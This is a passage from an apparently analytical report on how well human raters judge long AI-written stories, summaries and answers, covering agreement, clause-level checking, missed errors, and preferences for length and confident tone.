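Rating machine-written stories is closer to AI evaluation than rating student essays. *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023) compared GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with much smaller story generators and human authors on three datasets. These contained five-sentence stories about everyday events, fiction cut to ten sentences, and news stories that were typically about 20 sentences long. Three people rated each story from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, relevance to the title, common sense and interest. Crowd workers rated one set of stories, and 15 university volunteers rated another.

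Xie and colleagues measured agreement by correlating each rater's score with the average of the other two, and by counting how often all three gave the same score, which would happen 4% of the time if raters scored at random. The figures below are averages over the five qualities.

| Stories | Mean words | Crowd: correlation | Crowd: all three agree | University: correlation | University: all three agree |
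|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, 5 sentences | 42 | 0.74 | 23% | 0.51 | 25% |
| Fiction, 10 sentences | 131 | 0.64 | 20% | 0.54 | 12% |
| News, about 20 sentences | 354 | 0.54 | 14% | 0.39 | 11% |

Agreement among the crowd workers fell on both measures as texts got longer. The university raters also agreed least on the news stories, but as length increased from five to ten sentences, their correlation rose slightly while their exact agreement halved.

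Differences in the quality of the stories may explain this odd result. A correlation is higher when the texts differ more in quality, even if the raters are no more precise. In the university ratings, the average coherence scores of authors and systems had a standard deviation of 0.77 for the fiction and 0.47 for the everyday stories. Good and bad systems were far apart on the fiction, so raters could rank the stories similarly without agreeing on exact scores.

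The same explanation does not work well for the news stories. If the crowd workers' random errors stayed the same size, the standard deviation of story quality would have to shrink by about a third to lower the correlation from 0.74 to 0.54. The standard deviation of coherence scores between systems was nearly the same for everyday stories (0.54) and news (0.51). Stories by the same system may have varied less in quality, but something else probably contributed to the lower correlation.

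The difference could be due to length, but it could also be due to genre. The raters had to say how enjoyable each text was and how well it obeyed common sense, which are odd questions to ask about a news report, though natural for a short story. In the fiction set, the researchers had cut the human stories off after ten sentences, often before they reached an ending, and raters may have differed over how much to penalize that. The mix of systems also changed, from seven sources of everyday stories, counting the human writers, to five of fiction and four of news.

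Some of the "long" stories were much shorter than others. GPT-3's news stories averaged 147 words, while those of the other sources averaged between 374 and 499. GPT-3 also had the highest coherence scores, which Xie and colleagues suggest may be because its shorter stories were easier to read. Length is therefore confounded with the system that wrote the text within the news dataset.

Time pressure probably was not the main cause, at least for the crowd workers. Their pay covered about 87 seconds for each everyday story and 156 for each news story. At 240 words a minute, reading would take about 11 seconds for an everyday story and 89 for a news story, leaving a little over a minute to score either kind. Workers therefore had time to read the longer stories once, but not to reread them carefully.

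A better comparison would have used one genre and one set of systems, with each system writing the same story at several lengths. The study is weak evidence that agreement falls with length, and it provides no evidence about accuracy, because a story has no independently established score for coherence or interest.

### What carries over to AI text

These studies give some evidence that agreement and accuracy both decline modestly over the first few hundred words, a range that covers a typical chat answer. Research reports are much longer. Those written by the dedicated systems in *DRBench Pro* were 13 to 29 times as long as the average essay in Fleckenstein and colleagues' data. Studies of 300-word essays can't show whether people start to skim after 2,000 words.

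Raters in large testing programs also have advantages that most raters of AI text lack. Palermo's raters learned a rubric, studied examples of each score and had to pass a qualifying test. If hidden answers were 5% of their work, each rater scored nearly 10,000 answers on average, in batches that each covered a single question. The scoring system made them open every page of a long answer before entering a score. People who judge AI output often face a new question each time, with less guidance, so their accuracy could well fall faster as texts get longer.

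The bigger difference is that essay raters score writing quality, while fact-checkers look for individual errors. A student who writes badly on the first page will probably write badly on the next, so a rater can form a decent impression of an essay from its first page. Reading the first page of a report closely will not reveal a false figure on page fifteen. Skipping text therefore does less damage to an essay score than to a fact-check, and the decline in essay scoring probably understates the problem for long factual reports.

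Raters seem to find it harder to judge aspects of quality that depend on the whole text. In *Judgment accuracy in primary school EFL writing assessment*, Trüb, Möller and colleagues (2025) asked 200 trainee teachers to rate short English texts by sixth graders, and compared their ratings with those of two experts. Correlations with the experts ranged from 0.34 to 0.60 across nine criteria. The trainees were more accurate on vocabulary, spelling and grammar, which a rater can judge sentence by sentence, than on coherence and level of detail. The study did not test the effect of length, but coherence should be harder to judge when there is more text to hold in mind.

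Rewarding length on the grounds that better writers write more is also harder to justify for AI. A student with 30 minutes has to be fluent to write 500 words, but a language model can easily produce 5,000, so word count is a much weaker sign of its ability. Longer AI texts may still contain more content, but raters who reward length as they would in student essays would be prone to the length bias that researchers have studied in AI answers.

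The method applies to AI output better than the results do. An AI developer could hide expert-scored outputs of many lengths among ordinary ones, as Palermo's testing program did, and include length in the statistical model with a separate effect for each rater. This would show whether accuracy falls as outputs get longer, and whether it falls for all raters or only some. The main obstacle is the time that expert scoring takes. An expert can score a paragraph in a minute or two, but checking a twenty-page report thoroughly may take days, and experts could miss errors in it for the same reasons other raters do.

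## Long summaries rated as a whole or clause by clause

Dividing a long text into pieces should make it easier to judge. Someone who scores a 300-word summary as a whole has to find its mistakes and decide how much they matter, while someone who sees one clause at a time only has to decide whether it is true. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom et al., 2023) compared the two methods on summaries of long documents, and several later studies build on its results.

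### The experiment

The study used 120 summaries from two collections. SQuALITY pairs science fiction stories with summaries that average 227 words, and PubMed pairs biomedical papers with their abstracts, which average 205 words. People wrote 40 of the summaries and language models wrote the other 80.

Three people scored each summary as a whole for faithfulness, meaning that the source document supports what the summary states. Three people also marked every clause of each summary as supported or unsupported. A rater's score for the summary was then the average of these marks:

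F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

Here n is the number of clauses, and Fᵢ is 1 if the rater marked clause i as supported and 0 if not. Krishna and colleagues put all the scores on a 100-point scale and calculated the standard deviation of the three raters' scores for each summary.

| Summaries | Rated as a whole | Rated by clause | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 | 63% |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 | 38% |
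| PubMed, copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 | 21% |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 | 44% |

The models copied much of their PubMed summaries from the papers, so for half of these summaries the researchers blocked them from copying any run of six words. Clause rating helped least on the PubMed summaries, perhaps because a rater can verify a copied clause by searching for it, while checking a paraphrase takes more judgment.

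Krishna and colleagues concluded that researchers should rate long summaries by clause.

### Why the spread fell

The experiment varied whether raters judged whole summaries or single clauses, but it didn't vary summary length, so it can't show whether agreement falls as summaries get longer or whether rating by clause prevents such a fall. The researchers deliberately left out short summaries because a 24-word news summary has only two or three clauses, which makes the two methods nearly the same. The gap between the methods presumably widens with length, but averaging over more clauses would widen it even if raters were no better at judging clauses than whole texts.

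Averaging over many clauses shrinks the spread of scores so much that raters who ignored the text could have produced similar numbers. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) reports that the machine-written SQuALITY summaries in this experiment average 388 words. At ten words per clause, that is about 39 clauses. If three people tossed a coin for every clause, their scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/39), or 8.0 points. This is less than half the spread of the whole-summary ratings and not far above the 6.8 points of the real clause raters.

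The real raters agreed on individual clauses much more often than they would have by tossing coins. All three gave the same label to 82% of the SQuALITY clauses and 74% of the PubMed clauses, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.74 and 0.53. These figures are better evidence of agreement than the standard deviations, but there are no equivalent figures for whole summaries.

They also suggest that the raters' differences did not cancel out completely. When one of three raters dissents on 18% of clauses, the variance between raters on a single clause is 0.06. Over 39 clauses, independent disagreements would give a standard deviation of about 4 points rather than 6.8. Some raters were probably stricter than others throughout a summary, which would make ρ about 0.05 in the earlier formula for correlated errors.

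The two methods also used different raters. Krishna and colleagues took the whole-summary scores for SQuALITY from *SQuALITY* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2022). Those raters were four of the freelancers who had written the collection's own summaries. They saw three summaries side by side and scored each from 1 to 100. The clause raters were freelancers who had scored at least 85% on a test of spotting planted errors, which three of the nine candidates failed. They could also see highlighted source passages that might support each clause.

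Three freelancers rated the PubMed summaries as a whole. All had long experience of reading research papers, and two had doctorates in biomedical fields. They used a scale from 0 to 5, so each step is worth 20 points out of 100. If two raters give a summary 3 and the third gives it 4, the standard deviation is between 9 and 12 points, depending on the formula. A spread of 11.8 points is therefore fairly good agreement on such a coarse scale.

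The PubMed instructions suggested 15 minutes to read the paper and 5 minutes for each summary, or about 16 seconds per clause. In a later test on SQuALITY, clause raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause. If that difference is typical, some of the benefit of clause rating may come from making raters spend longer on the text.

Finally, a whole-summary score reflects how serious the rater thinks the errors are, which the clause average leaves out. Two raters might find the same three errors but score the summary 50 and 70 because they disagree about how serious those errors are. Clause rating removes this disagreement by giving every clause equal weight. Krishna and colleagues list this equal weighting as a limitation.

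A clause average weights every clause equally, so a mistake in a minor detail lowers it as much as a mistake in the main finding. This works for measuring how often a system makes errors, but less well for deciding which of two summaries would mislead a reader more. The equal weighting matters because errors are not spread evenly. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, analyzed 3,138 sentences from summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Errors were more common in complex sentences and in sentences that a parser placed further from the summary's main points.

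### The same ranking with less noise

Krishna and colleagues have a good reply to the objection about averaging. They used the human scores to test automatic metrics for summaries, and compared how precisely each rating method measured a metric's correlation with human judgment. On PubMed, the uncertainty in these correlations averaged 0.15 with clause ratings and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. Squeezing scores into a narrower range would not change a correlation, so the clause scores contained less noise relative to the real differences between summaries, which would not be true of scores from coin tosses.

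The two methods also ranked the systems in the same order, so clause rating seemed to measure the same thing as whole-summary rating, but more precisely.

The gain in precision is probably real, but these confidence intervals reflect only how much the raters differ. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly resampling the three raters of each summary, so a mistake that all three overlook doesn't widen the interval.

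The ranking was also an easy test, because almost any rating method would put the human writers first. In the ratings that Wang and colleagues collected, the average correctness score was 34.8 for one model, 45.4 for the other and 94.1 for the human writers, and every rater preferred the human summary on every question. The weaker model could read only the first 1,024 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,200. The only real test was whether both methods put the two poor models in the same order.

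The gap between people and models affects the correlations too. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* (2023) recalculated the correlation between the SQuALITY human scores and ROUGE-1, a metric that counts words shared with a reference summary. It was 0.6 with the human-written summaries included and −0.33 without them. The 0.6 therefore mostly reflects how far human writers were ahead of two weak models, and even a narrow interval around it would be little evidence of whether the metric can tell one machine summary from another.

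### Rating fewer clauses and highlighting the source

Clause rating is slow, so Krishna and colleagues tested what happens when each rater judges only a random half of the clauses. They compared these scores with scores based on all the clauses, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of summary pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, and at 0.89 about 94% of pairs stayed in the same order. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the full scores include the sampled half.

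The standard deviation between raters rose by 30 to 40%, close to the 41% expected from halving the number of independent judgments. When raters scored 30% or fewer of the clauses, the PubMed scores varied more between raters than the whole-summary ratings did.

Sampling clauses saves more time as texts get longer. A 9,000-word research report has around 900 clauses, which would take one person more than ten hours to check at 41 seconds each. The precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on how many clauses a rater checks, not on what fraction of the text they make up, so a random sample of 100 clauses would give about as precise an estimate for a long report as for a short one.

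But sampling is a poor way to find particular errors. If a report contains five false clauses and a rater checks a random tenth of the text, the rater has a 59% chance of seeing none of them. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may not work for summaries with very few errors, though the systems they tested in 2023 made so many that this was not a problem.

They also tested whether highlighting the relevant part of the source makes checking easier. They took clauses from human-written SQuALITY summaries and changed 50 of them by swapping a name or adding a negation. Raters then judged these and 50 unchanged clauses under three conditions: with no highlights, with highlights chosen by the best available program, and with highlights the researchers chose by hand.

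| Highlighting | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Median seconds per clause | First five clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 | 115.6 |
| By program | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| By hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Highlighting made no real difference to accuracy. It saved time on the first few clauses of a summary, but after that the raters knew the story and did not need it. Five raters answered a questionnaire and said highlights were most useful when a summary was mostly correct and closely copied from its source. An unsupported clause has no supporting passage to highlight, so they had to search the document anyway. Almost all of these raters thought they needed to read the whole document first.

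### High agreement and missed errors

The 93% accuracy is high, but it doesn't show that clause rating is more accurate than whole-summary rating, because nobody rated whole summaries containing the same planted errors. The test was also favorable to the raters. Half of the clauses were false, the errors were simple, and the raters had passed a screening test with the same kind of errors. Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk scored only 62% on that screening test, with a kappa of 0.15.

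The raters' mistakes in the highlighting test seem to have been largely independent. If two people are each right 93% of the time on evenly split labels and make unrelated mistakes, their kappa will be 0.74, close to the 0.71 that Krishna and colleagues found. Adding raters would help if the mistakes are independent.

Errors that models make on their own can be much harder to find. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three freelancers check 96 machine-written summaries of short stories sentence by sentence. The freelancers found errors in 35 summaries and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.85), which most researchers would take as a sign that the labels were correct.

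Subbiah and colleagues then tried two other methods. Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed disagreements until they reached a verdict. Separately, three more freelancers judged each whole summary after reading a list of possible errors from GPT-4. When the researchers combined the results and removed false alarms from the GPT-4 method, they had 60 summaries with errors.

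| Method | Fleiss' kappa | Flawed summaries found, of 60 | Sound summaries flagged, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers, whole summary with discussion | 0.27 | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers, whole summary with GPT-4's list | 0.23 | 50 | 15 |

The method with by far the highest agreement found the fewest flawed summaries. The zeros in the last column are guaranteed, because the researchers accepted every error that the first two methods found. One summary says that a man rejects and insults the main character, but in the story he rejects her and his husband insults her. Only the GPT-4 method caught this mistake.

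These results show that a group of raters can have a kappa of 0.85 and still miss 42% of the flawed texts. The comparison doesn't establish that whole-summary rating is better, because the researchers were more experienced than the freelancers and discussed their answers. Before the discussion, the researchers all agreed on only 46% of summaries. The kappas are also not directly comparable, because one measures agreement on sentences and the others measure agreement on whole summaries.

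A pilot used freelancers from the same website, which allows a closer comparison. When four of them judged each summary as a whole, at least three of the four accepted 64% of the summaries. The freelancers who rated sentence by sentence accepted 63.5%. So rating by sentence did not lead similar people to reject more summaries, although the rules for combining votes differed. Mechanical Turk workers in the same pilot accepted 97%, though at most 37.5% of the summaries were free of errors.

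None of this was due to length, since the summaries averaged only 139 words and the stories 767. Subbiah and colleagues still recommend rating by sentence or claim when it is important to avoid false alarms, because the errors raters find this way are usually real. To find as many errors as possible, they advise combining several methods and groups of raters.

### Agreement on summaries of different lengths

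Some evidence on length comes from Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*. Three people checked 4,190 sentences in 408 summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Most of the summaries were 5 to 15 sentences long. The researchers used the same error categories as an earlier study of short documents. On the long documents, 84% of labels matched the majority and kappa was 0.52, compared with 91% and 0.58 on the short ones.

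The share of labels that went against the majority rose substantially, from 9% to 16%. Koh and colleagues call the difference slight, which is true of kappa. Kappa can change little while disagreement rises this much if errors are more common in the long summaries, because that would lower the agreement expected by chance. The source documents were also much longer, so raters may have disagreed more because the evidence was harder to find.

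Across more datasets, agreement shows no clear trend with summary length. This table combines the agreement figures and average lengths that Zhong and Litman collected for several sets of summaries. The lengths are for machine-written summaries only.

| Summaries of | Average words | Unit of judgment | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (SQuALITY) | 388 | Clause | 0.74 |
| Government reports and scientific papers | 391 and 150 | Sentence | 0.52 |
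| Biomedical papers, rated by freelancers | 190 | Clause | 0.53 |
| Biomedical papers, rated by two doctors | 100 | Sentence | 0.11 |
| Legislation, rated by two attorneys | 86 | Sentence | 0.17 |

The shortest summaries had the lowest agreement, the opposite of what we would expect if length were the main influence. Error frequency is a more likely explanation. The summaries that the doctors and attorneys rated contained few errors, which lowers kappa. The SQuALITY set combined human summaries that were mostly right with machine summaries that were often wrong, a mix that favors a high kappa. This table is therefore not evidence that longer summaries are easier to rate.

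Zhong and Litman also looked at how researchers turn sentence labels into a label for the whole summary. Some report the percentage of correct sentences, while others label a summary as flawed if it contains any error. The second approach stops being useful once nearly every summary contains an error, as was already true of the machine summaries that Krishna and colleagues studied.

The choice of human label affects which automatic checkers look best. Zhong and Litman ranked eleven checkers against both kinds of label. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.99 on one dataset but −0.09 on the summaries from Krishna and colleagues. Zhong and Litman recommend percentages for long summaries unless nearly all the sentences are correct.

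Human labels may be less trustworthy for newer systems. Scores from one checker, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, correlated with human scores at 0.59 on summaries by older models, but at only 0.14 on summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Most of the other checkers had correlations near zero on the newer summaries. Zhong and Litman attribute this to subtle errors that the checkers missed, and they give convincing examples. But people miss subtle errors too, as the freelancers who checked the short stories did, so some of the checkers' apparent mistakes could be errors in the human labels. Better summaries also differ less in their error rates, which lowers any correlation.

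### What researchers report about their raters

Few papers give enough information to assess their human ratings. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that tested systems on long summaries (datasets averaging at least 150 words per summary). In 73% of the papers, nobody rated the long summaries. Twenty papers mentioned that human evaluation was difficult, slow or expensive.

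Of the 44 papers that included human ratings of long summaries, 37 used whole-summary ratings and 6 used smaller units. Although 33 had more than one rater per summary, only 12 reported how well the raters agreed. Most papers had people rate fewer than 50 summaries, and 2 released the individual ratings. None of the papers with PubMed ratings released them, so Krishna and colleagues had to collect new whole-summary scores for their experiment.

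In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) searched 9,172 papers from computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025 for human evaluations of long-form text, and coded 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand.

| | 2018–2022 survey | 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with human ratings | 44 | 284 |
| Reported agreement | 27% | 46% |
| Gave instructions for raters | 20% (or showed the interface) | 52% |

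Reporting appears to have improved, but the two samples differ. Mei and colleagues counted any free-form text as long-form, including dialogue, and only 26 of their 284 papers were mainly about summarization. They also gave credit for any information on a point, however brief. Even so, among papers with more than one rater, only 51% reported agreement. About 9% gave a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval for the human ratings, and none used a power analysis to decide how many texts people should rate. The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details the reviewers looked for.

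These percentages are approximate because the review also depended on human judgment. In a trial on five papers, the coders matched the lead researchers' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

Human evaluation is also becoming less common. At ACL, the field's main conference, the share of papers on long-form text that included human ratings fell from 66% in 2023 to 44% in 2025, as identified by a filter based on language models. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that used human ratings to check model graders.

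Accuracy was not among the 20 details. The closest were procedures for ensuring quality, such as training the raters (described in 22% of papers), and filtering out bad ratings, for example with attention checks (6%).

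## Preference for longer summaries and answers

Raters may prefer the longer of two texts without that preference getting stronger as texts grow. A constant preference would distort rankings of chat answers and research reports alike. If the preference grew with length, judgments of reports would be less accurate than judgments of answers.

There is fairly good evidence that raters prefer longer texts, but very little that this preference strengthens as texts get longer. Three of the main studies date from 2022 to 2024, and developers have since replaced the models they used, though raters' habits have probably changed less.

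### Summaries rated without the source

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of rating the same news summaries. Twelve systems summarized 100 articles, and three crowd workers rated each summary with each method. In the first method, workers didn't see the article. They imagined that each text summarized a longer news story and scored how good it seemed, from 1 to 5. In the second, they read the article and scored how well each summary captured all the important points and nothing else. In the third, they rated how similar each summary was to a reference summary. In the fourth, fact-based method, the researchers split the reference into single facts, and workers marked which ones each summary contained.

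The table shows how the scores correlated with the no-article ratings and with summary length. The correlations for systems are calculated across the 12 systems' average scores, and those for summaries are calculated across summaries of the same article.

| Rating method | No-article ratings: systems | No-article ratings: summaries | Length: systems | Length: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the article | – | – | 0.83 | 0.43 |
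| With the article | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Similarity to reference | −0.06 | 0.06 | −0.55 | −0.11 |
| Facts from reference, adjusted for length | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.30 | −0.01 |

Giving workers the article barely changed how the systems ranked. It had more effect on the scores of individual summaries, but workers still seem to have relied on preferences they already had. Liu and colleagues looked at four workers who had each rated about 20 examples. A worker's scores with the article correlated at 0.40 with the same worker's scores without it, but at only 0.19 with the scores other people gave with the article.

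Length explains part of the 0.93 correlation between systems' scores with and without the article. Controlling for length lowers it to 0.74, which is still high, so the workers also shared some preference unrelated to length. They scored GPT-3's summaries above those of an older system, BART, even though both averaged 69.5 words. GPT-3 received 3.76 to BART's 3.52 when workers had the article, and 3.72 to 3.58 when they didn't.

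Scores from workers who had the article tracked summary length more closely than scores from workers who did not. One would expect the opposite if people used length only as a substitute for checking. Longer summaries can cover more of an article's main points, and perhaps workers who knew those points gave credit for them. The setup may also have exaggerated the role of length, because workers scored the different systems' summaries side by side, which makes a short one stand out.

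### A confident tone

Tone is another surface cue, and researchers can change it more easily than length. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had five models write product descriptions, news summaries and answers to how-to questions. They gave the models instructions that the raters never saw. One was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain. Two more were to use short, simple words or long, technical ones.

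One group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of 1,500 responses, another checked them for errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers then checked a subset for errors themselves. The table gives the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers | Crowd rate as share of researchers' |
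|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowd workers reported fewer. The complexity of the language made little difference to what the workers reported.

The researchers found errors in 6 of 48 cautious responses, 12 of 59 with no instruction and 14 of 57 assertive ones. These counts are so small that the upward trend in their own labels could easily be chance. Overall, they found errors in about a fifth of the responses they checked, while the crowd workers reported them in about a twentieth, a gap that could not easily be chance. The researchers were not blind to tone, and Hosking and colleagues describe the labels as a useful estimate of the true error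 rate, but not a strictly unbiased one.

Individual workers probably found a larger share of the errors than these rates. In an earlier experiment with a similar setup, the researchers combined four workers' error labels by majority, counting a tie as half an error. If each worker independently found 30% of the errors and never raised a false alarm, the combined labels would contain only 22%, close to the 21% in the second row. The 9% for assertive responses would correspond to each worker finding about 18%.

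Workers also had little time to check facts, though they were told to look them up on Wikipedia or Google. They were paid £0.60 per pair of responses, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to read a prompt and two responses, check both for seven kinds of error and score them.

Length may also have contributed to the effect of tone. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer factual claims. A worker with three minutes can check more of a short response, and might miss fewer errors for that reason alone. The experiment is good evidence that crowd workers miss most factual errors when they are in a hurry, but weaker evidence that a confident tone by itself makes them miss more.

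Even when workers notice errors, their overall scores drop less than one might hope. In the earlier experiment, on 900 responses, a factual error lowered the quality score by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, while repetition lowered it by 0.53 and refusing a reasonable request by 0.95.

The appendix to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* plots quality scores against length for responses of up to about 300 words. Even within this narrow range, scores rise with length at first and then fall once responses start to repeat themselves. The workers also reported more factual errors in the shortest and longest responses than in those of medium length.

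### Reasons experts give for their choices

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between pairs of answers and explain each choice in a paragraph. Each pair contained a human answer from Reddit and either a GPT-3 answer or a less popular human answer. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and made 260 judgments of 140 pairs.

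The researchers coded 50 of these explanations and compared them with 50 from crowd workers who had judged answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the experts' choice 12 times and the crowd workers' choice 6 times. Crowd workers more often cited conciseness and specific detail, and said they preferred short, direct answers. Both groups cared most about whether an answer was easy to follow.

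The experts favored longer answers more often than the crowd workers did. Experts preferred the longer answer 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 80% of the time. In the WebGPT comparisons, crowd workers preferred the longer answer 52% of the time when one answer was written by a human and 57% of the time when both came from models.

The experts were not necessarily more biased, since an expert who wants an answer about baldness to cover every cause has a good reason to choose longer answers. Crowd workers who could not tell whether an answer was complete may have used brevity as a cue, so a surface cue can favor short texts as well as long ones. When crowd workers compared WebGPT's answers with human ones for coherence rather than overall quality, picking the shorter answer matched their choice 62% of the time.

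These comparisons are limited because the two groups judged different questions and systems, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention any given reason. People also can't always tell what swayed them, so a rater who preferred an answer because it looked thorough would probably write that it *was* thorough.

### Clinicians' preferences and safety ratings

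*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026), a much larger study of experts, analyzed 26,804 choices between pairs of answers to clinical questions. More than 730 clinicians in at least 28 countries made the choices without knowing which of 13 models had written each answer. They also scored answers from −2 to 2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness, with a negative score meaning a clinically meaningful failure.

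The researchers ranked the models with a Bradley–Terry model, which combines each model's wins and losses against different opponents into one strength score. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B failed in only 6.8% but ranked second to last among the 12 models with published scores.

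Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their figures support this for ranking models, since the correlation between preference strength and the harmlessness failure rate across the 12 models is −0.06, close to zero. (A plot in the paper reports −0.61, which the data for the 12 listed models do not reproduce.) But the models did not all answer the same questions. Some were given heart recordings to interpret, a task on which 87% of answers failed for accuracy, while others were given no images.

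Preference looks much better when clinicians compare two answers to the same question, which avoids that problem. For 5,168 pairs, the researchers compared each clinician's choice with the same clinician's scores. The table splits the results into three outcomes.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
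| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

When the two answers in a pair had different scores, clinicians chose the more accurate one 97% of the time and the less harmful one 93% of the time. Their preferences therefore usually matched the safety ratings in those pairs. The paper stresses that in 39% to 46% of choices the preferred answer was not rated safer than the other, but nearly all of those were ties, as one would expect when both answers are safe.

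The choices and scores match closely partly because the same person gave both. Someone who likes an answer may score it generously on everything. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect when they showed workers responses to the wrong prompt. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though being paired with the wrong prompt doesn't make a response less factual. A better test would have had one set of clinicians choose and another set score.

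The preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones. To see what drove the choices, the researchers predicted them from different groups of features and measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when predictions are no better than guessing and approaches 1 when they are perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness scores gave 0.55, while length, clarity and completeness gave 0.59. The researchers describe this as surface features outweighing safety.

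That description is too strong. Clinicians scored clarity and completeness themselves, and judging completeness takes medical knowledge, so it is not really a surface cue. The two groups of features also overlap heavily. Adding length, clarity and completeness to the safety scores improved the fit by only 0.18, to 0.73, and an unknown part of that gain is due to length.

The study also split its data by length in two ways.

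| | Shorter half | Longer half |
|---|---|---|
| *Split by case description* | | |
| Accuracy failures | 23.7% | 38.7% |
| Harmlessness failures | 22.0% | 36.9% |
| *Split by response* | | |
| Accuracy failures | 24.1% | 49.6% |
| Harmlessness failures | 22.6% | 49.7% |
| Correlation of preference with accuracy | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Correlation of preference with harmlessness | 0.25 | −0.14 |

The case description is part of the prompt, so its length is not output length. Longer descriptions probably come with harder cases, and the failures that increase with them are the models' mistakes, not the clinicians'.

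When responses were split by length, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate among shorter responses, but not among longer ones. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if clinicians judge long answers less well. But these are correlations across about a dozen models. If both correlations cover 12 models, a gap as large as the one for accuracy would occur by chance more than one time in ten. Longer responses may also have come from different models or answered harder questions. The failure rates in this analysis are also hard to reconcile with those for individual models, none of which exceeded 18% for harmlessness, so the two analyses presumably count failures differently. The result is a good reason to run a controlled experiment, but only weak evidence that clinicians judge long answers less well.

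### When longer answers are better

As with research reports, raters may prefer longer summaries because they contain more information. Among the 12 systems in Liu and colleagues' data, average summary length ranged from 56 to 78 words, and systems with longer summaries tended to cover a larger share of the reference facts (correlation 0.76). Workers who preferred the longer systems therefore mostly favored systems that covered more of these facts.

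Extra words did not always buy extra facts, though. One system, GSum, covered 44.5% of the facts in 78 words, while another, BRIO, covered 44.0% in 70. To allow for this, the researchers reduced the fact score f of any summary longer than the reference:

adjusted score = f · exp[(1 − length ratio) / α]

The length ratio is the summary's length divided by the reference's, and α sets how severe the penalty is. With α at 2, the value used for these articles, a summary twice as long as the reference keeps 61% of its score. After the adjustment, BRIO scores higher than GSum, 37.2 to 34.9.

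The researchers chose α to keep the adjusted score from correlating with length, so its near-zero correlation with length in the first table is not a finding. The score will also differ from the ratings of people who reward length for good reasons. Similarity to the reference has a related problem. All 12 systems wrote more on average than the reference's 55 words, and anything a longer summary added beyond the reference lowered its similarity score, even if the addition was useful. Neither measure can show how long a good summary should be.

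Researchers can separate length from content in three other ways. The first is to compare texts of **matched length**, as in the comparison of GPT-3 with BART. Any remaining preference must then come from something other than length. This method removes the effect of length but doesn't measure it. It can also produce unrepresentative samples, since a system that usually writes long texts may have left something out of its short ones.

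Researchers can also use regression to predict ratings from length and a separate measure of quality, but that measure has to be very good. Suppose raters judge quality perfectly and ignore length, longer texts tend to be better (a correlation of 0.5), and half the variance in the researcher's measure of quality is noise. With everything in standard units of true quality and length, the regression weights are 0.43 for measured quality and 0.29 for length. Raters who have no length bias would appear to have a substantial one, because length carries information about quality that the noisy measure misses.

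The most direct test is **padding**, in which the researcher adds words that contribute nothing and checks whether the rating rises. Yang and colleagues came close to this when they lengthened legal texts, though the additions may not have been empty. Unlike regression, which can overstate the bias, padding can understate it. Raters dislike repetition when they notice it, as the falling scores for the longest responses suggest, so crude padding might lower a rating even among people who reward less obvious wordiness.

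None of these is enough alone. A convincing study would pad texts without making them seem repetitive to readers, have independent experts confirm that the padding adds no information, and then ask other people to rate the texts.

### Whether the preference grows with length

The results for short summaries and for longer answers can be put on a common scale. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, a correlation r between them means that the longer of two texts gets the higher score with probability

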